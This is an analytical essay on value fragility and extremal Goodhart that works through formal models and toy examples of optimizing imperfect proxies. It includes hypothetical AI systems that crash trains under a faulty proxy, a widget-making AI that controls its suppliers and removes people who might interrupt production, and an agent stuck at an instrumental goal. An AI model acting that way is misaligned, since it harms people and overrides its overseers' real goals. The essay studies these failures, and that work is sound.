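# Value Fragility and Extremal Goodhart as Claims About "Most" Errors and "Most" High-Scoring States

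## What do the two claims say, and what is being counted?

Value fragility and extremal Goodhart are claims about what happens when an agent pursues a goal that is close to the right one but not identical. According to value fragility, which is a claim about goals, nearly everything people care about disappears if a powerful agent optimizes the future for slightly wrong values. According to extremal Goodhart, which is a claim about outcomes, the situations that score highest on an imperfect stand-in for value are mostly bad. Both claims developed in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, where people worry that a very capable system will pursue a flawed copy of human values, but neither requires the agent to be a machine.

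"Slightly wrong" and "mostly" are ambiguous, because a goal can be slightly wrong in many ways and there are many ways to count situations. The claim "most of these are bad" is not definitely true or false until someone specifies what "these" are and how much weight each one gets.

### The basic terms

A value function, which decision theorists usually call a utility function, gives every state of the world a number for how good that state is. In a school, for example, each way of running it, with its timetable, teachers and homework, is a state, and the value function scores each one by how well the pupils end up educated. Nobody can write that function down, so the head teacher uses a proxy, a function that stands in for the true one, such as the average test score. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) lists step count as a proxy for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for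 good research.

Optimization is the search for states that score high on some function. A head teacher who tries ten thousand timetables optimizes more than one who compares two. Regret is the true value of the best available state minus the true value of the state chosen using the proxy. If the best available school rates 90 for education and the school with the highest test scores rates 60, choosing by test scores gives a regret of 30.

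A perturbation is a change to the true value function that turns it into a proxy, such as ignoring everything except tests or counting homework at double its worth. A measure assigns weight to sets of things, so that "most" means "carrying most of the weight". Most school timetables are bad if every possible arrangement of lessons gets equal weight, including those with lessons at midnight, but most are probably tolerable if each timetable is weighted by how many schools use it. A base distribution is a measure that gives the probability of each state before anyone selects for a high proxy score.

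### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the claim in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals. Yudkowsky was answering readers who expected a future without human values to be strange but wonderful in its own way. He did not object to strangeness, but he thought that if the inheritance breaks, the future will "with very high probability" be dull and pointless, and he pictured a universe that some agent has filled with paperclips.

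This is a claim about what a good future requires. It leaves open how exact the inheritance must be, since "detailed" is a matter of degree. A future controlled by people with ordinary blind spots and disagreements might well meet the condition. So might one controlled by an agent that had absorbed human values in great detail but got a few of them a little wrong.

The version that circulates now is stronger because it requires only a small error. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the lesson that readers easily take from Yudkowsky: extreme optimization for a "slightly-wrong utility function" tends to end somewhere "valueless/horrible". The economist Robin Hanson titled his 2025 response to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, which puts the slogan in its most extreme form, as a question.

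Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings. The 2009 essay describes a few minds that have nearly all of human values but lack one part, and in each case that small omission ruins everything. But he draws a modest conclusion from these cases: "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though more than one possible blow would. Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Katja Grace, observes that these are rather particular sorts of small difference. He also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky generalizes. In it, an AI follows an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, and as the specification is mutated, the value the AI creates "falls off rapidly". This claim covers mutations in general rather than a few chosen omissions, and 255,000 texts differ from the original in exactly one byte.

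Carlsmith also distinguishes fragility from the question, often confused with it, of whether different agents would come to share the same values if they reflected long and well enough. Fragility concerns what happens after agents settle on their final values and someone optimizes the world for one set of them. Convergence and fragility can each hold without the other. Reflection might leave people with slightly different values, and each might find the other's ideal world nearly as good as their own. Or reflection might lead people from a wide range of starting points to the same values, yet a creature that ended up with slightly different ones could still build a world worthless to everyone else. Robust convergence among humans would make fragility matter less between them, but Carlsmith calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". His example of the danger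 is classical and negative utilitarians, who have a great deal in common but would, with unlimited power, seek maximal bliss and nothingness respectively.

### Extremal Goodhart

The other claim descends from Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people start to use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several different things can go wrong under that heading, and in December 2017 Scott Garrabrant published a list of four. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave the list a more formal setting. Each state *s* has a true goal value *G(s)* and a proxy score *M(s)*. A regulator, who can observe only the proxy, picks a threshold *c* and permits the states with *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* means selecting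 harder. The variants are:

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get players who are more exceptional for height than for skill.
- Extremal Goodhart: worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value "may be very different from the ordinary worlds" where people saw the proxy track the goal.
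- Causal Goodhart: the regulator intervenes on the proxy, and the intervention breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades on a report produces better grades and no learning.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. In the familiar story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

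Regressional and extremal Goodhart both arise from selection alone. In the regressional case, if the noise is well behaved, a higher threshold on the proxy still raises the expected goal value, though the goal lags behind the proxy. In the extremal case, a higher threshold may not raise it at all. Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal Goodhart to two sources. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well in the observed range and badly outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The world may also change regime, as when wind damage keeps increasing in a storm but an anemometer past its design limit reads too low.

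Under their definition, extreme states "may" differ from ordinary ones, which by itself implies nothing about how many extreme states are bad. People add the "most" when they use the idea to predict what strong optimization will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) comes close to a "most" claim with the remark that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, whereas optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Which outputs are typical depends on a base distribution.

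Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility. The argument is roughly that a true value function and a slightly wrong one may agree well across the limited range of states people normally encounter, but extreme optimization searches a much larger space, where the agreement breaks down. If it breaks down completely, knowing that a state has the highest score under the wrong function gives no information about its true value, so the best guess is the average true value of "a random point in the space". Random arrangements of matter are worthless to most people, so on this argument the optimized future is too. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement fails. It also needs a probability distribution from which to draw the random point.

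### Set, measure, property

A counting claim involves a set, a measure on that set, and a property that most members of the set are supposed to have. *V* denotes the true value function and *U* denotes the proxy.

In value fragility, the things being counted are perturbations. Each perturbation *e* in some set *E* produces a proxy *U* = *V* + *e*, and the claim is that the perturbations whose proxies lead to disaster carry more than half of the weight on *E*. The choice of *E* has to capture what "slightly wrong" means, so someone must decide what makes an error small.

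In extremal Goodhart, the proxy *U* stays fixed and the things being counted are states. The claim is that, under the base distribution, the probability that *V(s)* is low given *U(s)* ≥ *c* exceeds one half for high enough *c*.

The property must be specified as carefully as the other two parts. "Almost nothing of worth" describes a universe of paperclips, which is nearly valueless but not hellish, while Carlsmith's "valueless/horrible" includes hellish universes too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) fixes a level η and calls a proxy η-catastrophic if optimization without limit always brings expected human value to η or below, whatever the starting distribution and the style of optimizer. Setting η to the lowest value any state can have gives total catastrophe, and higher settings also cover partial losses.

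One of their examples has few enough states to count by hand. An AI system controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. If both trains go straight, the human value of the result is 0.9. If one turns needlessly, the delay lowers the value to 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train turns. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. Suppose the system's value function matches the human one in three of the four states but gives the crash a score of 1.0. A system that maximizes this proxy crashes the trains. The regret is 0.9, the largest possible at this junction.

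Whether most errors are disastrous depends on which errors are counted, even when the junction, the human values and the optimizer stay the same. If the error always raises one state's score to 1.0, and each of the four states is equally likely to be affected, the regrets are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so one perturbation in four causes the crash. If the error instead replaces one state's score with a random number between 0 and 1, the optimizer chooses the crash only when the crash is the affected state and its new score is above 0.9, which happens one time in forty. If engineers check the system's values in every state except the crash, because nobody wants to stage one, and the untested score comes out at 1.0, then every perturbation in the set is disastrous.

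### "Exists", "most" and "selected"

The junction also shows why it helps to distinguish three statements: that a disastrous case exists, that most cases are disastrous, and that the case an actual process selects is disastrous.

Cross and colleagues prove statements of existence. Beyond the junction, they show that in a broad class of worlds, for any test of agreement with human values that tolerates even a small error, some catastrophic proxy passes. They acknowledge that this leaves open how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and that answering this would require a prior distribution over proxies, which their model does not include. Yudkowsky's line about the blows that shatter all value is also a statement of existence. But he makes a claim about "most" in the same essay, where he expects "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" (agents that always choose the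 action with the highest average value by their own lights) to settle into repeating the best thing they have found. The essay does not specify a measure over possible maximizers.

Word order matters even in claims without "most". *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two readings of the warning that optimizing a misspecified goal is fatal. On the first reading, every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, but that amount could differ between goals and, for some, could be more than anyone will ever apply. On the second, far stronger reading, a single amount of optimization is dangerous for all misspecified goals.

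Even a true claim about "most" cases does not settle what will happen, because real processes rarely pick cases by sampling from the measure used for counting. Whoever writes down or trains the value function selects the perturbation. Most strings of letters are gibberish if every string counts equally, but that is no reason to expect gibberish from a novelist. Likewise, if most value functions in some abstract space are bad, that is evidence about a trained system only to the extent that training resembles a draw from that space.

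The optimizer then selects the state with the highest proxy score rather than drawing one at random. Suppose that before optimization, both trains at the junction go straight 90 percent of the time and crash 0.1 percent of the time. Under the faulty proxy, only the straight run and the crash score at least 0.9, so the crash makes up about one part in nine hundred of that group under the base distribution. Nearly all high-scoring outcomes are fine, yet a system that picks the highest score crashes the trains every time. Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* explains that an agent that maximizes *U* will "seek out upward divergences of U from V", without any malice, because very high scores tend to occur where the proxy score is too high. He adds that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which this happens.

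## What happens when one part of human values is left out?

The simplest way to get a value function slightly wrong is to leave something out of it. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* all take this form. One mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind values the feelings that people most enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It feels as though it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these. In the converse example, an agent makes real discoveries but puts no value on subjective experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not quite sure whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

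The argument behind these examples combines a claim about agents with a claim about value. The first is that an agent whose value function has no term for some feature of the world will not protect that feature for its own sake, so the feature disappears whenever it gets in the way of something the agent does value. The second is that some features matter so much that a future without them is worth almost nothing, whatever else it contains.

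People who doubt the claim about agents often say that any sufficiently intelligent mind would get bored, because boredom is useful. Yudkowsky replies that only part of boredom is useful. Every agent must divide its effort between exploration (looking for better options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). An efficient agent explores for as long as the search is likely to be worthwhile, then repeats the best option. People also want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, a desire Yudkowsky regards as a particular product of human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer about an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI would not experience boredom by default, and that if it did, it would not be bored by the same things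 as people.

The claim about value is a moral judgment, and people disagree about it. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with people having perfect experiences inside a machine. He also knows a few people who think consciousness matters much less than Yudkowsky thinks it does. If his friends kept their views after long reflection, they would effectively be paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards. The loss of boredom would therefore ruin the future according to some human value functions and hardly harm it according to others. Mathematical models can support the claim about agents, but they must assume the claim about value.

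### Why ignored variables go to extremes

The best-known statement of the claim about agents comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

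To see why the values would be extreme, suppose a farm has 100 acres to divide between wheat and woodland, and an optimizer maximizes only wheat. Every acre of woodland it clears yields more wheat, so it clears all the woodland.

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares connect Russell's remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which concerns maximizing a weighted sum over a region with flat sides. They write that the extreme outcome is certain in that setting and tends to occur in more general ones, but "certain" is too strong. The theorem guarantees that if a best point exists, at least one corner of the region is a best point, but other points may tie with it. If the woodland stood on slopes too steep for wheat, clearing it would gain nothing, and the optimizer could leave any amount standing.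 Russell's "often" is more accurate, because a variable outside the objective goes to an extreme when it competes with the variables in the objective.

Another doubt concerns objectives that ask only for an ordinary amount of something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI that builds widgets. Conventional methods produce 10, efficient ones produce 15, and taking over the universe produces 10^60. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the universe, but an AI with a target of exactly 15 seems to have none. The difficulty is that production varies from day to day. If the AI's score is −(*w* − 15)², where *w* is the number of widgets, then its expected score is

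−var(*w*) − (E(*w*) − 15)²

where E(*w*) is the average number and var(*w*) is the variance, a measure of how widely the number varies around that average. Efficient methods are enough to get the average right. But reducing the variance further always improves the score, so the AI has a reason to build spare capacity, control its suppliers and remove anyone who might interrupt production. A modest target for the number of widgets brings with it an extreme target for reliability.

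### A model with a cost limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace Russell's "often" with a theorem by specifying how the variables compete. Their model has these parts:

- A state is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature of the world that people care about.
- The true value function *V* is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any feature is better if the others stay the same.
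- A cost function *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing. A state is affordable only if *C(s)* ≤ 0, which is the cost limit.
- Each feature has a lower bound, and it cannot fall any further.
- The proxy *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in some of the features, but at least one feature does not affect it at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the features outside the proxy unmentioned.

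Neth calls a proxy of this kind a subset proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a robot starts from some initial state and changes it gradually, staying within the cost limit, until the proxy score is as high as possible. They assume almost nothing else about how the robot works.

They prove that if the robot's path converges to a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof runs as follows:

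1. Suppose that in the final state some unmentioned feature *k* is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce *k* slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on *k*. The cost falls, because cost increases with every feature.
3. Spend the saving on a feature *j* that the proxy does include. Because the cost function is continuous, some small increase in *j* fits within the cost limit.
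4. The proxy score is now higher than before, because it strictly increases with *j*. The supposed final state therefore did not have the highest proxy score, and the robot would not have stopped there.

The robot uses up the features its objective leaves out, even if it doesn't dislike them, because giving up any amount of them, however small, lets it raise its score.

Neth points out that this proof never uses the assumption that true value increases with every feature, so the result also covers a proxy that people chose because it usually goes along with what they want. If people care only about *x* and optimize a correlated feature *y*, *x* still ends up at its lower bound, provided the two compete for the same resources. Neth takes this to explain why correlations disappear under heavy optimization. Without further assumptions about the path, however, the robot could take a week or a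 million years to approach the final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens for every other pair of features the designers might have chosen.

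If the lower bounds are zero, the best state gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. The robot gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and the other two features nothing, for a total of about 14.1. If the proxy had left out only one of the four features, that feature would still have fallen to zero, as the theorem requires, but the total would have been about 17.3, a loss of 13 percent rather than nearly all of the value.

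### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving a feature to its lower bound is not necessarily bad, and their main theorem identifies when it is. For any level of value *u*, consider all the states that are worth at least *u* and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask whether this set is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if the set is compact, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or is worth less than *u*.

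They prove that this holds for every *u* if and only if subset proxies can do unlimited harm, in the following sense. For any subset proxy, any feature it omits and any level of value *u*, however low, there is a threshold such that if the feature's lower bound is below it, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true value down to *u* or less.

To prove that compactness leads to harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same exchange as before. Compactness guarantees that among the feasible states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound on the feature the proxy omits is low enough, the robot can reduce that feature a little more from that state and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state worth at least *u*, so the robot must end up in a state worth less than *u*. For the converse, they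 take a case where compactness fails and construct a proxy and a path along which the robot keeps improving its score while true value repeatedly returns to *u* or higher.

Diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact if the value and cost functions meet some conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. Suppose value and cost are each sums of separate contributions from the features, the extra cost of another unit stays above some positive minimum, and each feature's sensitivity falls toward zero as the feature grows. Then each further gain in the proxy's features adds less and less value, while the cuts needed to offset its cost lose at least as much value as earlier cuts did.

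These results depend on the robot being free to reduce the features its proxy leaves out. If it must hold them at their initial levels, and the proxy is the true value function with those levels filled in, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can guide the robot to the best state by regularly replacing the proxy. Each new proxy must include the features with the highest and lowest current sensitivity, and everything else must stay fixed. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters, but this remedy requires them to know every feature's sensitivity and to hold constant things they may be unable to observe.

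### A small example, and two objections

Neth's own example has two features, which could be happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is possible only if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each additional unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. In the best state, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. The proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Maximizing it raises *x* to about 4.25 and reduces *y* to 0, for a true value of about 4.25. The regret, or shortfall from the best state, is about 2.4.

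Whether this makes the world worse depends on the starting point. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and uses 16 of the 20 units of the budget. The robot can first increase *x* without reducing *y*, which raises true value to nearly 6.6. After that, it can add happiness only by reducing beauty. When *x* reaches 4, *y* has fallen to 2 and true value is back at 6. By the end, true value is 4.25. If the world instead starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, the robot ends in the same place, so true value rises by 0.25.

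Neth's first objection to the compactness theorem comes from this second start. The sets in the example are compact, yet optimizing the proxy improves the world, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The theorem implies only that the proxy would do harm if the lower bound were low enough. If beauty could go down to −10, the robot would give up ten units of it for an extra 0.07 units of happiness, and the final state would be worth about −5.7. Some real features may have very low bounds, such as suffering, which can get much worse than it is. But the features in Yudkowsky's examples seem to be bounded at zero, since a universe cannot contain a negative amount of consciousness or novelty.

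His other objection is that compactness rules out any value function with a minimum. Suppose that no state is worth less than some number *m*. Then the feasible states worth at least *m* are all the feasible states, and these extend downward forever once the lower bounds are set aside, so the set is not compact. Neth illustrates this by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that compresses every number into the range from 0 to 1, to the sum *x* + *y*. The sigmoid preserves the ranking of states, so the best state and the robot's choice stay the same and the robot's choice is still worse, but compactness fails. This matters for value fragility because Yudkowsky describes a lost future as null, which suggests that value has a floor somewhere near zero, and in that case the theorem does not apply.

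### The balance conditions

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. The robot reduces all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so under this condition its final state cannot be one of the best, and regret is greater than zero. Accepting Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best, not about how good any state is or how the others rank. Neth supports it by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A fair agreement would give something to at least one of the people whose interests the proxy leaves out.

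Minimal Balance can fail even when the sets are compact. Neth gives a case in which the first units of *x* require a lot of resources and true value is *x* + 2*y*. The best feasible state then contains no *x*, so optimizing a proxy that omits *x* still reaches that state.

Actual Balance, the stronger condition, holds if some unmentioned feature is currently above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current state. If it holds, a robot that maximizes the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the existing world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and he compares it to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should tear down a fence before finding out why it is there. In his example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, (3, 3) and (2, 2), but Actual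 Balance holds only for (3, 3).

In the example, the bad starting points are those worth more than 4.25, where Actual Balance holds. If every feasible starting state is equally likely, the proxy improves the world about 58 percent of the time. If the world starts with all its resources in use, the proxy never improves it. A world whose people already use their resources fairly well is much closer to this second case, so it has more to lose from a subset proxy than a poor or badly organized world does.

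Actual Balance does not establish how much the world loses. Neth shows that the condition survives any transformation that preserves the ranking of states, which he counts as an advantage because people can accept it without believing that value has a precise scale. But because the condition depends only on rankings, it can hold whether the decline is slight or catastrophic. In Neth's example, the robot ends at 4.25 on the original scale when it could have reached 6.64, and at about 0.986 on the sigmoid scale when it could have reached about 0.999. The conclusion that almost nothing of worth remains, and not just that the world is worse than today, also requires the claim from Yudkowsky's argument that the missing feature is indispensable to value.

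### What deletions show about "most"

Some omissions do far more harm than others. In another of Neth's examples, true value is *x* + 2*y* and the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. If the lower bounds are zero, optimizing a proxy that omits *x* loses nothing, because the best state has *x* = 0, while optimizing a proxy that omits *y* loses half the value.

In *Varieties of doom*, the blogger JDP estimates the probability that all the important features would survive if AI systems replaced humanity. JDP assigns a probability to each of six properties: that the successors would be conscious, that there would be more than one of them, and that they would care about each other, get bored, avoid wireheading (stimulating their own reward systems instead of living), and actively learn. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 0.46, which JDP reduces to one third because the list is incomplete.

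JDP then multiplies the six probabilities of failure and gets about a 4 in 10 million chance of a paperclip universe that retains nothing of value. Commenters objected that, in Yudkowsky's view, losing any one of the properties would ruin the future. On that reading the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.46, or 54 percent, more than a million times higher. Both calculations use the same probabilities, and the only difference is the assumption about value. One commenter also questioned multiplying the probabilities, since that treats the properties as independent. If whatever makes an AI care about others also tends to make it curious and averse to repetition, the chance that it has all six is higher than 0.46.

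Even if every deletion of a feature were disastrous, it would not follow that most errors are. Suppose that the true value function is a weighted sum of features and that an error consists of changing the weights. Leaving out a feature then means setting its weight to exactly zero. With two features, the possible proxies form a plane, and the deletions form two lines in it. A randomly chosen proxy will almost certainly lie on neither line. The same is true for any number of features and any smooth distribution over the weights, meaning one that gives no single value of a weight positive probability. Deletions therefore have measure zero among the possible errors.

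A smooth distribution can be the wrong choice when people write down an objective by hand, because they forget some features and cannot measure others, and any feature they leave out gets a weight of exactly zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have this situation in mind, as does Neth. If the designers of a proxy flip a coin for each feature to decide whether to include it, nearly every possible proxy omits at least one. With ten features, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible lists do. This is a reasonable model of a committee choosing a few indicators of national welfare, but a poor model of a process that adjusts many weights by small amounts, which will rarely set any of them to exactly zero.

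A small enough weight can also have the same effect as a weight of zero. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, suppose the proxy gives beauty a weight *w*, so the robot maximizes *x* + *wy*. If *w* is less than 1/19, the robot still chooses the state with no beauty. Each deletion therefore has nearby proxies that are just as harmful, and together these do have positive measure. How much of the space they take up depends on what happens when a proxy includes every feature but weights some of them wrongly.

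## What happens when every part is kept but the balance is slightly off?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace questioned whether conclusions about omitted values apply to errors in general. She observed that the usual examples of value fragility involve a person who writes down human values and leaves something out entirely. She was not convinced that even a small gap between a description and what is truly good would mean losing everything. She thought a future run on slightly wrong values might still strike people as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one, and she expected values learned from data to contain milder errors than omissions.

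Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* uses a phone number to illustrate the intuition that a nearly correct value function may not lead to a nearly correct outcome. Dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to the friend they wanted, because a number that differs by one digit belongs to a stranger. The analogy holds for value functions only if a slightly different function sends an optimizer to a very different world, which is true of some slightly different functions but not others.

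### Wrong weights

A tradeoff proxy rises with every feature that matters but trades the features off at the wrong rates. Neth's example of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), with true value *x* + *y* and the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, can be adapted to show how much true value is lost by optimizing such a proxy. The proxy is (1 + *d*)*x* + (1 − *d*)*y*, where *d* is the size of the error. At *d* = 0 the proxy is the true value function, and at *d* = 1 it ignores beauty.

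An optimizer shifts resources toward happiness until a little more budget would raise the proxy score equally whether it went to happiness or beauty. The budget needed to raise *x* slightly is proportional to 2^*x*, and likewise for *y*, so this happens when 2^*x* and 2^*y* are in the ratio (1 + *d*) to (1 − *d*). Together they use all 20 units, so 2^*x* = 10(1 + *d*) and 2^*y* = 10(1 − *d*). True value is then log₂(100(1 − *d*²)), which is below the maximum by −log₂(1 − *d*²). The formula holds until *d* = 0.9, when beauty reaches its lower bound of 0.

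| Error *d* | Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.46 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 22% |
| 0.9 or more | 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 36% |

A proxy that counts happiness three times as heavily as beauty loses 6 percent of the best value. For small errors, the loss is proportional to the square of the error *d*, so an error ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

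These numbers also show how common harmful proxies near a deletion are. Negative values of *d* overweight beauty. If every *d* between −1 and 1 is equally likely, one proxy in ten drives a feature to zero, about four in ten lose more than 10 percent of the value, and none loses more than 36 percent.

Neth mentions a person who knows that value is a weighted sum but does not know the weights, and so uses the unweighted sum as a proxy. Under the same limit, if happiness matters three times as much as beauty, this person loses about 5 percent of the best attainable value. In this case, including the right features matters much more than weighting them correctly.

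### Why small errors can be cheap

The loss grows with the square of the error because the optimizer starts from a peak in true value. If true value had a slope there along the edge of what is possible, a small step in one direction would raise it, and the state would not be the best. So the first small step away lowers true value very little, and each further step lowers it more.

In a discussion that followed Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this idea to sketch when value is fragile. He approximates the true value function around its best state with its second-order expansion, the smooth dome that fits it most closely there. The dome may curve steeply in some directions and be almost flat in others, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measure the curvature in each direction. If the constraints on the world allow movement only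 in the flat directions, every reachable state nearby is almost as good as the best one. If they allow movement in the steep directions, an error that pushes the optimizer that way causes a large loss of value.

Wentworth's dome gives the price of a given displacement. The size of the displacement depends on the proxy, and the same kind of approximation covers it. Let *t* be the distance from the best state along the edge of the possible, and suppose that near *t* = 0

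true value ≈ best value − ½*at*²

proxy ≈ constant + *gt* − ½*bt*²

Here *a* is the curvature of true value, *b* is the curvature of the proxy, and *g* is the slope that the error introduces. The optimizer stops where the proxy peaks, at *t* = *g*/*b*, and the loss is ½*a*(*g*/*b*)². In the happiness and beauty example, *a* and *b* are equal, so the loss depends only on the size of *g*. If the proxy is much flatter than true value, even a tiny slope moves the optimizer far and causes a large loss.

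Wentworth said that his toy model has a very long list of problems. One limitation is that an expansion around the best state gives no information about distant states. At the railway junction, the faulty proxy was exactly right about the best state but wrong about the crash, and calculating the curvature near the best state would not have revealed the danger.

### The wrong form

Optimizing some proxies loses all the value, even though they rise with every feature and have nearly the right weights, because they combine the features in the wrong way. Suppose happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) are each worthless without the other, so that true value is *x* times *y*, and suppose *x* + *y* ≤ 10. The best state has 5 of each, for a value of 25.

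Someone who doesn't know that the features must go together might use the proxy 1.01*x* + *y*. Near the best state this looks like a good approximation, because a little more happiness and a little more beauty are equally valuable there, and the proxy's weights for them differ by only 1 percent. But every unit moved from beauty to happiness raises the proxy score by 0.01, so the optimizer goes all the way to (10, 0), which is worth nothing.

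The proxy *x*^1.01 times *y* contains a similar 1 percent error but keeps the product. It is highest at about (5.025, 4.975), where the loss is about 0.0025 percent.

The curvature formula explains the difference. On the line *x* + *y* = 10, the additive proxy is straight, so *b* is zero and nothing stops the optimizer before the end of the line. The multiplicative proxy curves almost exactly as true value does.

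A slightly wrong weight does far more damage when the proxy adds *x* and *y* than when it multiplies them. With a proxy of the form *wx* + *y*, every positive weight except exactly 1 leads to a worthless corner, and at exactly 1 all the points on the line tie. So if *w* has any smooth distribution, however tightly it clusters around 1, the optimizer ends up with zero value. With a proxy of the form *x*^*w* times *y*, the fraction of value lost is ((*w* − 1)/(*w* + 1))², which is 11 percent at *w* = 2 and does not reach half until *w* is nearly 6.

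The straight limit also contributes to the disaster. Under the earlier limit, where each additional unit of *x* requires giving up more *y*, an optimizer with the proxy 1.01*x* + *y* stops close to the best state and loses less than 0.01 percent of the achievable value. Diminishing returns in the world can make up for a proxy that lacks them. When neither the world nor the proxy has diminishing returns, a 1 percent error is enough to take the optimizer to an extreme.

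### A small tilt on a flat set

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, found a related failure in a case where true value is a weighted sum. Their agent moves among three states. The "common state" gives no reward, and an attempt to leave it for the "instrumental goal" succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 and is useful only as a route to the "terminal goal". The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns the agent to the common state. The agent's performance is its average reward per step, which is the sum of the three states' rewards, each weighted by the fraction of time the agent spends in that state.

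With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 1,000, an agent that keeps going round needs 102 steps per lap on average and earns 999 per lap, or about 9.8 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 10 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. By the proxy, going round earns about 9.9 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 10, so the agent stays there forever. The error of 11 is about 1 percent of the reward of 1,000. If the proxy had given 9, the agent would have kept going round and lost nothing. With happiness and beauty, the optimizer moved gradually away from the best state, but here it jumps from the best result to the worst at a threshold.

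Marklund and colleagues explain the jump geometrically. The agent can rarely reach the terminal goal, so the possible ways to divide its time form a very flat triangle, and a slight shift in the rewards changes which corner scores highest. But the error is small only relative to *M*. The agent can average at most 9.8, and the loss of 10.8 is about as large as the error, consistent with a general bound on the harm from errors that are small everywhere.

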